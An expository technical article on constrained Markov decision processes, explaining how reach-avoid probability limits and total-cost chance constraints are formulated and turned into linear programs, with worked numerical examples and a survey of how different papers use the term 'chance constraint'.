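# Limits on the Probability of Reaching a Set and Limits on the Probability of a High Total Cost in Markov Decision Processes

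## The two constraints and the decision model behind them

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that makes a series of decisions in an environment whose responses are partly random. At each step the agent observes the current state, picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the possible new states depend only on the current state and action. The usual problem is to find the rule for choosing actions that earns the highest average total reward.

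Many applications add a second requirement, for instance that a vehicle must not use too much fuel. If this requirement limits an average, such as average fuel per trip, the model becomes a constrained MDP. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, list operations research, robotics, telecommunications and finance as fields where such models are relevant. The standard reference, Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), reduces the problem to a linear program, which maximises a linear function under linear equations and inequalities. Solvers routinely handle even very large linear programs.

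Other constraints concern probabilities. A reach-avoid constraint limits the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe set of states, or sets a minimum probability that it reaches a goal without entering the unsafe set first. A total-cost chance constraint limits the probability that the cost accumulated over a run exceeds a threshold. Both allow a small share of runs to go wrong, but they differ greatly in how easily they fit into the linear program for averages. Explaining why requires describing the model in some detail.

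### States, actions and policies

A finite MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a distribution $\mu$ of the first state. A cost $c(s,a)$ has the same form as a reward, but the agent tries to keep it low. A run over $T$ steps is a sequence $s_1,a_1,s_2,a_2,\dots,s_T,a_T,s_{T+1}$. The probabilities, rewards and costs may change from step to step, in which case they carry an index $t$. Models without a fixed last step usually include a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^{t-1}$.

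A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far in the run, a Markov policy uses only the current state and the step number, and a stationary policy uses only the current state. Each kind can be deterministic, always choosing the same action given the same information, or randomised, with the agent making a new random draw at every step.

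The agent can also randomise just once, by drawing one policy from several at the start and following it to the end. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, call this lottery over policies a mixed policy. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, rely on an older result that a single draw at the start is equivalent to fresh draws at every step, in that lotteries over deterministic policies can do whatever randomised history-dependent policies can.

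### A two-step example

An agent has two steps, and at each it goes either fast or careful.

| Choice | Reward | Budget spent | Probability of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, either step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast, step 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Fast, step 2 | 11 | 1 | 0.2 |

If an accident happens, the agent still keeps the reward for going fast and the run continues. The risk at step 2 doesn't depend on whether an accident happened at step 1. An agent that goes fast both times earns 16, spends 2 units, and has at least one accident with probability $1-0.9\times0.8=0.28$.

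Suppose the agent's owner is considering two limits. The first, a reach-avoid constraint with "accident" as the unsafe set, keeps the probability of any accident to at most 0.15. The second, a total-cost chance constraint, keeps the probability of spending more than 1 unit in total to at most 0.1. It helps to first solve an easier version in which average spending must be at most 1.5. For that version the agent needs to know only which step it is at, because a past accident doesn't affect its rewards, spending or options.

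### The occupancy measure

The tool that makes constrained MDPs tractable is a change of variables. Instead of describing a policy by its choice probabilities, one describes it by how often it ends up taking each action in each state. For a policy $\pi$ let

$$x_t(s,a)=\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(s_t=s,\;a_t=a),$$

the probability that at step $t$ the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. These numbers together form the occupancy measure. If one makes the step number part of the state, the index $t$ disappears and $x(s,a)$ is simply the expected number of times the agent takes $a$ in $s$.

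Averages are linear in $x$, and the reason is short. The reward at step $t$ equals the sum, over all pairs $(s,a)$, of $r_t(s,a)$ times an indicator that is 1 if the agent is in $s$ and takes $a$ at that step, and 0 otherwise. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and the expectation of the indicator is $x_t(s,a)$. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} r_t(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\sum_{t}\sum_{s,a} r_t(s,a)\,x_t(s,a).$$

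The rewards are fixed numbers, so the right-hand side is a weighted sum of the unknowns. The same holds for average cost. Each step contributes its own term, so the argument doesn't depend on how the choices at different steps are related. The average reward is much harder to work with in the original variables, the choice probabilities. The probability of being in some state at step 3 involves products of the choice probabilities at steps 1 and 2, so the average reward is a polynomial in them.

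Not every table of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The numbers have to respect the dynamics, and two sets of equations express this:

$$\sum_a x_1(s,a)=\mu(s),\qquad \sum_a x_{t+1}(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}P_t(s'\mid s,a)\,x_t(s,a).$$

The first fixes where runs begin. The second requires the probability of being in $s'$ at step $t+1$ to equal the total probability that flows into $s'$ from step $t$. These flow-balance equations hold for every policy, including history-dependent ones, because the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

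The converse also holds, and without it the change of variables would be of little use. Given any $x\ge 0$ that satisfies the flow-balance equations, the policy

$$\pi_t(a\mid s)=\frac{x_t(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}x_t(s,a')}$$

has exactly $x$ as its occupancy measure. Mifrani and Noll (2025), in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*, prove this by induction over the steps. At step 1 the total for each state is $\mu(s)$, and the policy splits that total in the right proportions. If the policy reproduces $x$ up to step $t$, the flow-balance equation gives it the right probability of being in each state at step $t+1$, and the formula again splits this correctly among the actions. Where the denominator is zero the agent never visits that state at that step, so any action will do.

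Given the occupancy measure of any history-dependent policy, the formula produces a Markov policy with the same occupancy measure, and so with the same average reward and average cost. As long as the objective and all the limits are averages, an agent therefore gains nothing by remembering more than the current state and step. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, proves the matching result for discounted problems without a last step, where even a stationary policy is enough.

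### The linear program for an average-cost limit

With the step number folded into the state, the problem of earning the most subject to an average cost of at most $C$ becomes

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \text{the flow-balance equations},\\ & \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,x(s,a)\le C,\\ & x(s,a)\ge 0 .\end{aligned}$$

One solves this linear program and applies the division above to the solution to get the policy. There is one unknown for every combination of step, state and action, and one equation for every combination of step and state. A problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 50 steps therefore has 500,000 unknowns and 50,000 equations, which is large but ordinary for modern solvers. The cost limit adds one constraint, and a limit on a second cost would add another. The size of the program depends mainly on the number of states,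 so any change to the model that multiplies the states also multiplies the size of the program.

The discounted version differs only in its flow-balance equations, which become

$$\sum_a x(s',a)=\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a).$$

This form appears in Tercan and Ozay's paper and in the course notes *Linear programming formulation*. Some writers multiply $x$ by $1-\gamma$ so that its entries add up to one. They must then multiply the cost limit by the same factor, which is easy to forget when copying a formula between sources.

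*The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Dufour and Piunovskiy, 2013) describes two difficulties that arise in problems with neither a last step nor a discount. The expected number of visits can be infinite, as happens when the agent may wait in some state forever. The linear program can also have solutions that correspond to no policy. For example, if a state leads only back to itself and no run ever reaches it, its flow-balance equation reduces to $x=x$, which any positive number satisfies. If that state carries a reward, the program would count reward that no policy can collect. The usual remedy, which Dufour and Piunovskiy attribute to Altman's book among others, is to assume that every run eventually enters an absorbing state, which the process never leaves and where nothing further accrues. A fixed last step, as in the two-step example, avoids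 both difficulties.

### The example with an average-spending limit

The example has four unknowns, one for each choice at each step. Both flow-balance equations just require that the agent do something:

$$x_1(\text{fast})+x_1(\text{careful})=1,\qquad x_2(\text{fast})+x_2(\text{careful})=1.$$

The objective is $5\,x_1(\text{fast})+11\,x_2(\text{fast})$ and the limit is $x_1(\text{fast})+x_2(\text{fast})\le 1.5$. Each unit of average cost adds a reward of 11 at step 2 but only 5 at step 1, so the agent should go fast at step 2 as much as possible. Since $x_2(\text{fast})$ is a probability, it can be at most 1, so the solution is $x_2(\text{fast})=1$ and $x_1(\text{fast})=0.5$. The division then gives the policy, which is to go fast with probability 0.5 at step 1 and always go fast at step 2. The average reward is $2.5+11=13.5$.

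The best deterministic policy that satisfies the limit goes carefully and then fast, which earns 11. A policy that randomises but ignores the step number could go fast with probability 0.75 at each step, for an average of 12. Only a policy that randomises and also uses the step number reaches 13.5.

The solution randomises at only one step because linear-programming solvers commonly return a corner of the feasible region. A corner solution has no more positive entries than there are equations and binding limits, and every state the agent visits needs at least one positive entry. Without a cost limit, each visited state has exactly one, so the corners are deterministic policies, as the course notes point out. One cost limit allows one extra positive entry, so the agent randomises between two actions in at most one state.

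A cost limit can also make the best behaviour in a state depend on where runs tend to begin. Without limits, there is always one deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. The blog post on the reward hypothesis gives an example with a left state and a right state. In the left state, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which adds 1 to the main reward and subtracts 1 from a second reward. In the right state, it has no choice and gains 1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the second reward must average at least zero.

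Let $\beta$ be the probability of starting on the left. When $\beta$ is above one half, the agent must stay put there with probability at least $(2\beta-1)/\beta$. If every run starts on the left, it can never move. If 60% of runs do, it has to stay only a third of the time, and if half of them or fewer do, it can always move. This is because the constraint applies to the average over all runs, so runs that start on the right allow more movement in runs that start on the left. For the same reason, Tercan and Ozay stress that a change in the starting distribution generally means solving the constrained problem again, and their paper bounds how much reward is at stake if one keeps the old policy.

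### Both constraints in symbols

Let $U$ be the unsafe set and $\delta$ the accepted probability of entering it. The first form of the reach-avoid constraint is a cap:

$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi}\big(s_t\in U\ \text{for some } t\le T+1\big)\le\delta .$$

This is the same as requiring that the whole run stay outside $U$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Control engineers tend to write the constraint this way, and they call it a joint chance constraint because it covers all the steps together.

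The second form involves a goal set $G$, which has no state in common with $U$, and a required probability of success $p$:

$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi}\big(\text{for some } t\le T+1:\ s_t\in G\ \text{and}\ s_k\notin U\ \text{for all } k<t\big)\ge p .$$

Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues use essentially this definition in their 2024 paper. The two forms classify some runs differently. A delivery robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies any cap on entering an unsafe area, but every run fails under the floor because the robot never reaches its goal. If a robot delivers its parcel and then falls down the stairs on the way home, the run counts as a success under the floor, which ignores what happens after the goal, but as a violation under the cap.

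Both constraints apply to the whole run, and a limit on the risk at each step is much weaker. In the example, an agent that goes fast twice never takes a risk above 0.2 at any one step, but its probability of having at least one accident is 0.28. The gap grows with the number of steps. With an independent 1% risk at each of fifty steps, the probability that something goes wrong is about 0.39. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) argue that for tasks with a fixed end, a guarantee on the whole run is generally more meaningful than one on each step. Over an infinite horizon, a guarantee on the whole run is often unattainable, because under mild assumptions the probability of staying safe forever is zero.

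The probability of a safe run is also an average, but of a product of indicators, one for each step, each equal to 1 if the state at that step is safe and 0 otherwise (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026, *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*). The occupancy measure by itself can handle sums over steps but not such products. Adding a flag, a state variable that records whether the agent has already entered $U$, solves this problem.

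For the total-cost chance constraint, let $D=\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)$ be the cost accumulated over the run, $C$ a threshold and $\alpha$ the accepted probability of exceeding it. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, set it beside the average-cost limit:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[D]\le C\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{P}^{\pi}(D>C)\le\alpha .$$

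They also call the second a value-at-risk constraint, a term from finance. The inequality inside the probability is strict, so a run whose total cost equals the threshold is acceptable. In the example, total spending can only be 0, 1 or 2, so the owner's second limit means that spending may be 2 in at most one run in ten.

The policy that earns 13.5 breaks both of the owner's limits. Its accident probability is $0.5\times0.28+0.5\times0.2=0.24$, above the permitted 0.15. Its average spending is exactly the 1.5 that the warm-up allowed, but it spends 1 unit in half of its runs and 2 units in the other half, and the second limit permits spending 2 units in only a tenth of runs. Whether a run overspends depends on what the agent does at both steps of that run. The occupancy measure treats each step separately, so in general it does not contain that information.

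## Deciding which constraint a requirement calls for

Requirements for an agent usually come as sentences, such as "don't hit anyone" or "make the fuel last". A designer has to turn each sentence into a formula, and different formulas lead to different policies. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven formulas common in research on learning safe policies from experience, and they advise choosing by the level of safety the problem demands. Their advice determines how strict a limit should be, and the five questions below, asked in order, usually determine what to limit.

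### Questions to ask of a requirement

The choice depends first on whether the harm is a single event or builds up. A single event, such as a collision, calls for a reach-avoid constraint, since any state can be classified as a collision or not. Harm that accumulates, such as fuel use over a trip, calls for a limit on the total. A harm that depends on the worst moment of a run also calls for a reach-avoid constraint. If a boiler bursts once its pressure passes some level, the highest pressure of the run passes that level exactly when the run enters a state with pressure above it. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same translation between a limit on the highest cost along a run and a ban on entering an unsafe region.

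The choice depends on whether repeat occurrences matter. If the first collision wrecks the robot, later ones do no further harm, and the probability of any collision is the right quantity to limit. (Whether reward earned after the collision should still count is a separate decision.) If collisions only scrape the bumper, each scrape has its own repair bill, so the owner cares how many there are. A limit on the average number of scrapes is an ordinary expected-cost constraint, which the linear program for averages handles without changes. A limit on the probability of more than three scrapes is a total-cost chance constraint.

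A limit on the probability of a high total cost needs a threshold, so the next step is to look for a natural budget, a level at which something changes. A tank has a capacity, and an airport gate has a closing time. A company's fuel bill has no such level because each extra litre costs about as much as the last. A limit on the average is enough there. Where there is a budget, the average can mislead. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) describes overloads and failures as rare, costly events whose probability an average limit doesn't directly control.

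The choice also depends on the horizon. For a van that makes 300 trips a year, a limit of 5% per trip is much looser than a limit of 5% per year. If the trips are independent, the yearly limit allows a risk of only about 0.017% on each. For tasks with no natural end, where staying safe forever is often impossible, *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a moving window, requiring that from every safe state the next $T$ steps stay safe with at least a set probability. The risk still adds up across windows. With a level of 99% per window, the guarantee for 200 windows in a row is only $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%.

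Lu and Yi deal with endless runs by discounting the costs instead. Discounting suits some costs, but not fuel burnt from a tank. With a discount factor of 0.99, a litre burnt at step 100 counts as only 0.37 litres, so the discounted total can stay within the budget after the tank has run dry.

The last question is whether the limit must hold for the whole run or for each step. Some limits naturally apply to each step. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the example of a maximum dose each time a patient receives a drug, set to prevent severe side effects. A budget for the whole run doesn't enforce such a limit. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can keep to its average budget and still take isolated unsafe actions.

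### Four requirements worked through

A **no-collision** requirement calls for a reach-avoid cap, with the colliding states as the unsafe set, because a collision is a single event, a second one hardly matters, and the requirement covers the whole flight or drive. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita et al., 2026), whose experiments include a drone that has to dodge moving obstacles, gives a limit on the probability of a collision during an episode as a typical requirement in robotics. If the drone must also get somewhere, the floor on the probability of reaching a goal safely fits better.

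A model with discrete steps checks for collisions only at those steps. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) notes that adding up the risks at waypoints can understate the risk, since a robot may hit something between waypoints. The steps therefore have to be short, or the unsafe set has to include a margin around each obstacle.

**Fuel must last.** This requirement calls for a total-cost chance constraint because fuel use adds up over time. The threshold $C$ is the fuel in the tank at the start, and the horizon ends at the next filling station. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery is empty, and treat it as a case where the accepted probability $\alpha$ is zero.

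Running out of fuel is also an event. If the state includes the fuel gauge, then "gauge at zero" is a set of states that a reach-avoid constraint can require the car to avoid. This doesn't make the problem smaller, because the gauge is itself a running total. The choice of constraint does matter when the car can refuel on the way, because total consumption may then exceed the tank's capacity without the car ever running out. The requirement then concerns the lowest reading of the gauge, so the gauge has to be in the state and the constraint should be a reach-avoid one.

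**Exposure below a dose.** Exposures add up, and the dose limit is the budget, so this too is a total-cost chance constraint. If the limit applies to a year and the model covers one shift, the designer has to subtract the dose the worker has already received that year. Each exposure may also have its own cap, as in the drug example. The chance constraint treats a dose just over the limit and a dose ten times the limit as equally bad. Jiang and colleagues list a limit on the expected excess as another option, which suits cases where the size of the excess matters. If harm grows in proportion to the dose, with no threshold, a limit on the average dose is enough.

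**Arrival before a deadline.** In *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor describe a driver who must choose a route to catch a plane when the time needed for each stretch of road is random. The driver cares more about catching the plane than about the expected driving time. Suppose the gate closes in 60 minutes. One route always takes 50 minutes, and another takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and 120 minutes otherwise. The second has the lower average, 48 minutes, but the driver misses one plane in ten. The cost is minutes and the threshold is 60, so this is again a total-cost chance constraint. Xu and Mannor instead require the total reward to reach a target. Counting each minute as a reward of $-1$ and setting the target to $-60$ gives the same condition.

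A deadline can also fit the reach-avoid form. In Xu and Mannor's example, each step is a stretch of road, so the number of steps doesn't give the elapsed time. If each step lasted one minute, "arrive within 60 minutes" would mean reaching the goal set within 60 steps.

### The number of unsafe visits and the probability of any visit

Wachi and colleagues list two easily confused formulas for avoiding unsafe states. One limits the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states, and the other limits the probability of ever entering them. Suppose one robot drives into a flooded area in a tenth of its runs and stays there for ten steps, while another crosses the edge of the flood for a single step in every run. Both spend an average of one unsafe step per run, but the first enters the flooded area with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 1.

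A run that enters the unsafe set spends at least one step there, so the expected number of unsafe steps is never smaller than the probability of entering. A limit of $\delta$ on the expected number therefore guarantees the same limit on the probability. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) uses an expected count as a stricter substitute for the probability. The size of the gap between the two matters when setting up the linear program.

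*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) seems to contradict this, describing the cumulative constraint as a more lenient form of the probabilistic one. Which is stricter depends on the number on the right-hand side. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) averages the probability of being safe over all the steps, and notes that requiring this average to exceed $1-\delta$ is necessary but not sufficient for whole-run safety at that level. With $\delta=0.05$ and fifty steps, such a limit allows up to 2.5 unsafe steps per run on average, whereas the limit that guarantees whole-run safety allows 0.05. Readers should therefore check whether a cumulative safety limit applies to the number of unsafe steps or to their share of all steps.

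### Each step and the whole run

As the first section showed, small risks at each step can add up to a large risk over a run. The size of that risk depends on whether violations tend to happen in the same runs. With a 1% risk at each of fifty steps, the probability of at least one violation can be as low as 1%, if the same 1% of runs are unsafe at every step, or as high as 50%, if no run is unsafe more than once. A 1% limit on each step allows both cases.

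One can still choose limits for single steps that are strict enough for the whole run. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, derive how strict they must be. The probability of at least one violation is at most the sum of the probabilities at the separate steps. If each of $N$ steps is safe with probability at least $s$, the whole run is safe with probability at least $1-N(1-s)$. Guaranteeing a level $S$ for the run therefore requires

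$$s\ge 1-\frac{1-S}{N}.$$

A 95% chance of staying safe over fifty steps requires a 99.9% chance at each step, and over a thousand steps it requires 99.995% at each step. Wang and Gros argue that on long missions the per-step requirement comes close to banning all risk.

The two-step example shows both problems. If the owner applies the limit of 0.15 to each step separately, the agent can always go fast at step 1 and go fast with probability 0.75 at step 2. It then earns 13.25 on average but has an accident with probability 0.235. Splitting the allowance equally, with at most 0.075 at each step, lowers the accident probability to 0.144 and the average reward to 7.875. The agent does better by using the whole allowance at step 2, where it goes fast with probability 0.75. It then earns 8.25 on average with an accident probability of 0.15. Methods exist for dividing the allowance unequally,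 but Wang and Gros note that they require a lot of computation and are still conservative.

A limit on the whole run applies only to the probability as seen from the start. After some bad luck, the agent may be in a state from which its chance of finishing safely is far below $S$, without having broken the limit. Wang and Gros show that this chance stays constant only on average over all runs, with failed runs counting as zero. If the requirement is that nobody should face a high risk at any point, the limit has to hold from every safe state, as it does in the moving-window version by Shen and colleagues.

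When the accepted risk is zero, limiting the risk at each step is equivalent to limiting the risk over the whole run, because a run with a finite number of steps is certain to be safe exactly when every step is certain to be safe.

### Working out what a paper means by "chance constraint"

The term "chance constraint" means only that a constraint involves a probability. A "joint chance constraint" can cover the whole run, but Wang and Gros (2022) report two other uses in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*. Some authors mean all the safety conditions at a single step, and others mean all the steps that a controller looks ahead, which are usually fewer than the steps in the whole task. Wang and Gros avoid the term and call a limit on one condition at one step "individual", a limit on all conditions at one step "stage-wise", and a limit on the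 whole run "mission-wide".

"Chance-constrained MDP" also has several meanings. Xu and Mannor use it for a limit on total reward, Lu and Yi for a limit on discounted total cost, and Shen and colleagues for their moving-window constraint. Mestres and colleagues use "probabilistic constraint" to mean safety over the whole run, but *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies it to accumulated cost.

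The probability in a requirement can also describe uncertainty about the model itself. Varagapriya, Singh and Lisser (2025), in *Convex Approximations of Random Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, treat the costs, and in one version the transition probabilities, as random. Their "joint chance-constrained MDP" requires several expected costs to stay within their limits with a given probability. Xu and Mannor illustrate this kind of problem with many identical machines that share unknown parameters. Random variation between the machines averages out, and the remaining risk is that the parameters are unfavourable.

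To tell which meaning a paper intends, look at what stands inside the probability.

| Inside the probability | What the constraint limits | Names in use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states of the run are safe | Entering the unsafe set during the run | Joint or mission-wide chance constraint, probabilistic constraint | Schmid and colleagues |
| The state at one step is safe, with a separate limit for each step | Risk at each step | Stage-wise chance constraint, sometimes joint | Wang and Gros (2022) |
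| The next $T$ states are safe, given a safe state now | Risk over a moving window | Joint chance constraint, chance-constrained MDP | Shen and colleagues |
| A sum of costs or rewards passes a threshold | High total cost or low total reward | Chance-constrained MDP, value-at-risk constraint, probabilistic constraint | Xu and Mannor |
| An expected cost stays within its limit | Risk from unknown model parameters | Joint chance-constrained MDP | Varagapriya and colleagues |

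Some authors, including Mestres and colleagues, also write whole-run safety as an expectation, without a probability sign. The meaning of $\alpha$ varies too. Jiang and colleagues use it for the accepted probability of failure, while Xu and Mannor use it for the required probability of success, so an $\alpha$ of 0.1 in the first paper can set the same limit as an $\alpha$ of 0.9 in the second.

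## Turning a reach-avoid limit into a linear program

The linear program for averages can limit any sum of contributions from separate steps. The probability of ever entering the unsafe set $U$ is such a sum if we count only the first entry in each run. How we count first entries depends on whether the run stops at $U$ or continues.

### When entering the unsafe set ends the run

Suppose a run ends as soon as it enters $U$, as when a collision wrecks the robot. We can model this by making $U$ absorbing, with no reward inside it, and charging a cost of 1 on entry and nothing at any other time. A policy's expected total cost then equals its probability of ever entering $U$. *Robust optimal policies for Markov decision processes with safety-threshold constraints* (Dimitrova, Fu and Topcu, 2016) accordingly treats a limit on the probability of reaching error states as a special case of an expected-cost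 constraint.

The proof takes a few lines. Let $E_t$ be the event that the run is in $U$ at step $t$ and was outside $U$ at every earlier step. A run can enter for the first time only once, so no two of these events can happen together. A run enters $U$ at some point exactly when one of them happens. The probabilities of events that exclude each other add up, so

$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(\text{the run ever enters }U)=\sum_{t=1}^{T+1}\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(E_t).$$

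To express the right-hand side through the occupancy measure, let

$$p_t(s,a)=\sum_{s'\in U}P_t(s'\mid s,a)$$

be the probability that action $a$ in a safe state $s$ leads straight into $U$. In the modified model nothing ever leaves $U$, so a run that is in a safe state at step $t$ cannot have entered before. Hence

$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(E_{t+1})=\sum_{s\notin U}\sum_a p_t(s,a)\,x_t(s,a),$$

which is linear in $x$. Runs that start inside $U$ add the constant $\mu(U)$, which is usually zero.

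The full program for earning the most while entering $U$ with probability at most $\delta$ is then

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{s\notin U}\sum_a r_t(s,a)\,x_t(s,a)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a x_1(s,a)=\mu(s) && \text{for } s\notin U,\\ & \sum_a x_{t+1}(s',a)=\sum_{s\notin U}\sum_a P_t(s'\mid s,a)\,x_t(s,a) && \text{for } s'\notin U,\ t<T,\\ & \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{s\notin U}\sum_a p_t(s,a)\,x_t(s,a)\le\delta-\mu(U),\\ & x_t(s,a)\ge 0 .\end{aligned}$$

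The program has no unknowns for the unsafe states because nothing happens in them. It therefore has fewer unknowns than the program without a safety limit, and only one extra row.

In the two-step example, take the version in which an accident ends the run, with the agent keeping the reward for the step on which it happened. The flow-balance equations are

$$x_1(\text{fast})+x_1(\text{careful})=1,\qquad x_2(\text{fast})+x_2(\text{careful})=1-0.1\,x_1(\text{fast}),$$

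since a tenth of the runs that go fast at step 1 never reach step 2. The owner's limit of 0.15 becomes

$$0.1\,x_1(\text{fast})+0.2\,x_2(\text{fast})\le 0.15 .$$

Going fast earns 50 per unit of risk at step 1 (5 divided by 0.1) and 55 at step 2 (11 divided by 0.2). The limit allows 0.15 units of risk, so no policy within it can earn more than $55\times0.15=8.25$. The policy from the previous section that uses the whole allowance at step 2, by going fast there with probability 0.75, earns exactly that. The only deterministic policies within the limit are going fast only at step 1, which earns 5, and never going fast.

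Randomising matters as much in an example by Dimitrova and colleagues. A cautious policy reaches the goal in 30% of runs without any risk, and a bolder one reaches it in 90.25% of runs but enters an error state in 9.75%. If the limit is 5%, the cautious policy is the only deterministic one allowed. Taking the bold option half the time raises the success rate to 60.1%, with a risk just under 4.9%. The linear program would use the full 5%, taking the bold option about 51% of the time for a success rate of about 60.9%.

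### When the run continues

In the original version of the example, the run continues after an accident, so charging 1 for every accident no longer gives the probability of having at least one. An agent that always goes fast has $0.1+0.2=0.3$ accidents on average, but its probability of having at least one is 0.28. The difference of 0.02 is the probability of an accident at both steps, which the average counts twice.

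As the previous section showed, limiting the average number of accidents is safe but reduces reward. If the owner limited the probability of an accident to 0.28, an agent that always goes fast would satisfy the limit and earn 16. Limiting the average to 0.28 would rule out that policy, and the best remaining one, which goes fast at step 1 only 80% of the time, earns 15.

To count first entries only, add the flag from the first section to the state. Its value $f_t$ is 0 as long as the run has stayed outside $U$ and 1 from the first entry onwards. The state is now the pair $(s_t,f_t)$. The original state moves exactly as before, and the new flag follows with certainty from the old flag and the new state, so the transition probabilities still depend only on the current state and action. In symbols, writing $x_t(s,f,a)$ for the occupancy measure of the larger model, the flow-balance equations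 for $f=0$ and $f=1$ are

$$\begin{aligned}\sum_a x_{t+1}(s',0,a)&=\mathbf 1[s'\notin U]\sum_{s,a}P_t(s'\mid s,a)\,x_t(s,0,a),\\ \sum_a x_{t+1}(s',1,a)&=\sum_{s,a}P_t(s'\mid s,a)\,x_t(s,1,a)+\mathbf 1[s'\in U]\sum_{s,a}P_t(s'\mid s,a)\,x_t(s,0,a),\end{aligned}$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The limit charges only for moves into $U$ made while the flag is still 0:

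$$\sum_{t}\sum_{s,a}p_t(s,a)\,x_t(s,0,a)\le\delta-\mu(U).$$

Rewards don't depend on the flag, so the objective sums $r_t(s,a)\,x_t(s,f,a)$ over both of its values. For the agent that always goes fast, the flag is still 0 at step 2 in 90% of runs, so the left-hand side is $0.1+0.2\times0.9=0.28$, which is correct. The optimal policy under the owner's limit of 0.15 differs from the one that earns 8.25, because an agent that has already had an accident can go fast at step 2 without using more of the allowance.

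The flag at most doubles the number of states, so the first section's problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 50 steps grows from 500,000 unknowns to at most a million. The flag is unnecessary when the state already shows whether an entry has happened, for example because the robot's bumper is permanently dented.

A floor on the probability of reaching a goal set $G$ without first entering an unsafe set $U$ needs a flag with three values. In their 2024 paper, Schmid and colleagues start the flag at 1, which means the run is undecided. It changes permanently from 1 to 2 if the run enters $G$, or from 1 to 0 if the run enters $U$. Induction over the steps shows that the flag ends at 2 exactly when the run has reached $G$ safely. The floor requires the total probability of moving from 1 to 2, plus the probability of starting in $G$, to be at least $p$. If there is no unsafe set, the flag is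 never 0, so two values are again enough.

For the plain cap, Schmid and colleagues reverse the flag convention above, using 1 for a run that is still safe and 0 for one that has failed.

A designer can also impose a cap and a floor together. If the delivery robot from the first section drops off its parcel and then falls down the stairs, that run counts toward both the floor and the cap. To track this, the flag needs four values: nothing yet, goal reached and still safe, goal reached and then unsafe, and unsafe before the goal. Each limit is then one row in the same linear program.

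Schmid and colleagues solved three such problems for a simulated vehicle moving for 15 steps on an 11 by 11 grid, with 12 possible actions. The cost was the sum of the chosen speeds. When the vehicle had to avoid the unsafe regions, the safest policy succeeded with probability 94.7% at a cost of 11.87. With a required probability of 90%, the optimal policy succeeded with exactly that probability at a cost of 3.63, less than a third as much. The calculation took 391 seconds on a desktop processor with a two-valued flag and 579 seconds with a three-valued flag, close to the 2 to 3 ratio of the numbers of states.

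The 90% holds for the grid model. The same policy succeeded in about 86% of 10,000 simulated runs of the vehicle's continuous motion. The linear program is exact for the model it is given, so errors in that model carry over to the probability of an accident.

### The same program in terms of values

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with one unknown for each constraint of the original. Whenever the original has an optimal solution, so does the dual, and the two optimal values are equal. Here the unknowns of the dual are a value $V_t(s)$ for each state and step, and a number $\lambda\ge 0$ that acts as a price per unit of risk. For the version in which entry ends the run, the dual is

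$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimise}\quad & \sum_{s\notin U}\mu(s)\,V_1(s)+\lambda\,\big(\delta-\mu(U)\big)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & V_t(s)\ge r_t(s,a)-\lambda\,p_t(s,a)+\sum_{s'\notin U}P_t(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')\quad\text{for all } t,\ s\notin U,\ a,\end{aligned}$$

with $V_{T+1}=0$. For a fixed $\lambda$, the smallest values that satisfy the constraints are the most the agent can still earn from each state after paying $\lambda$ for every unit of risk. A higher price lowers these values but raises the second term of the objective, and the minimisation finds the price at which the two balance.

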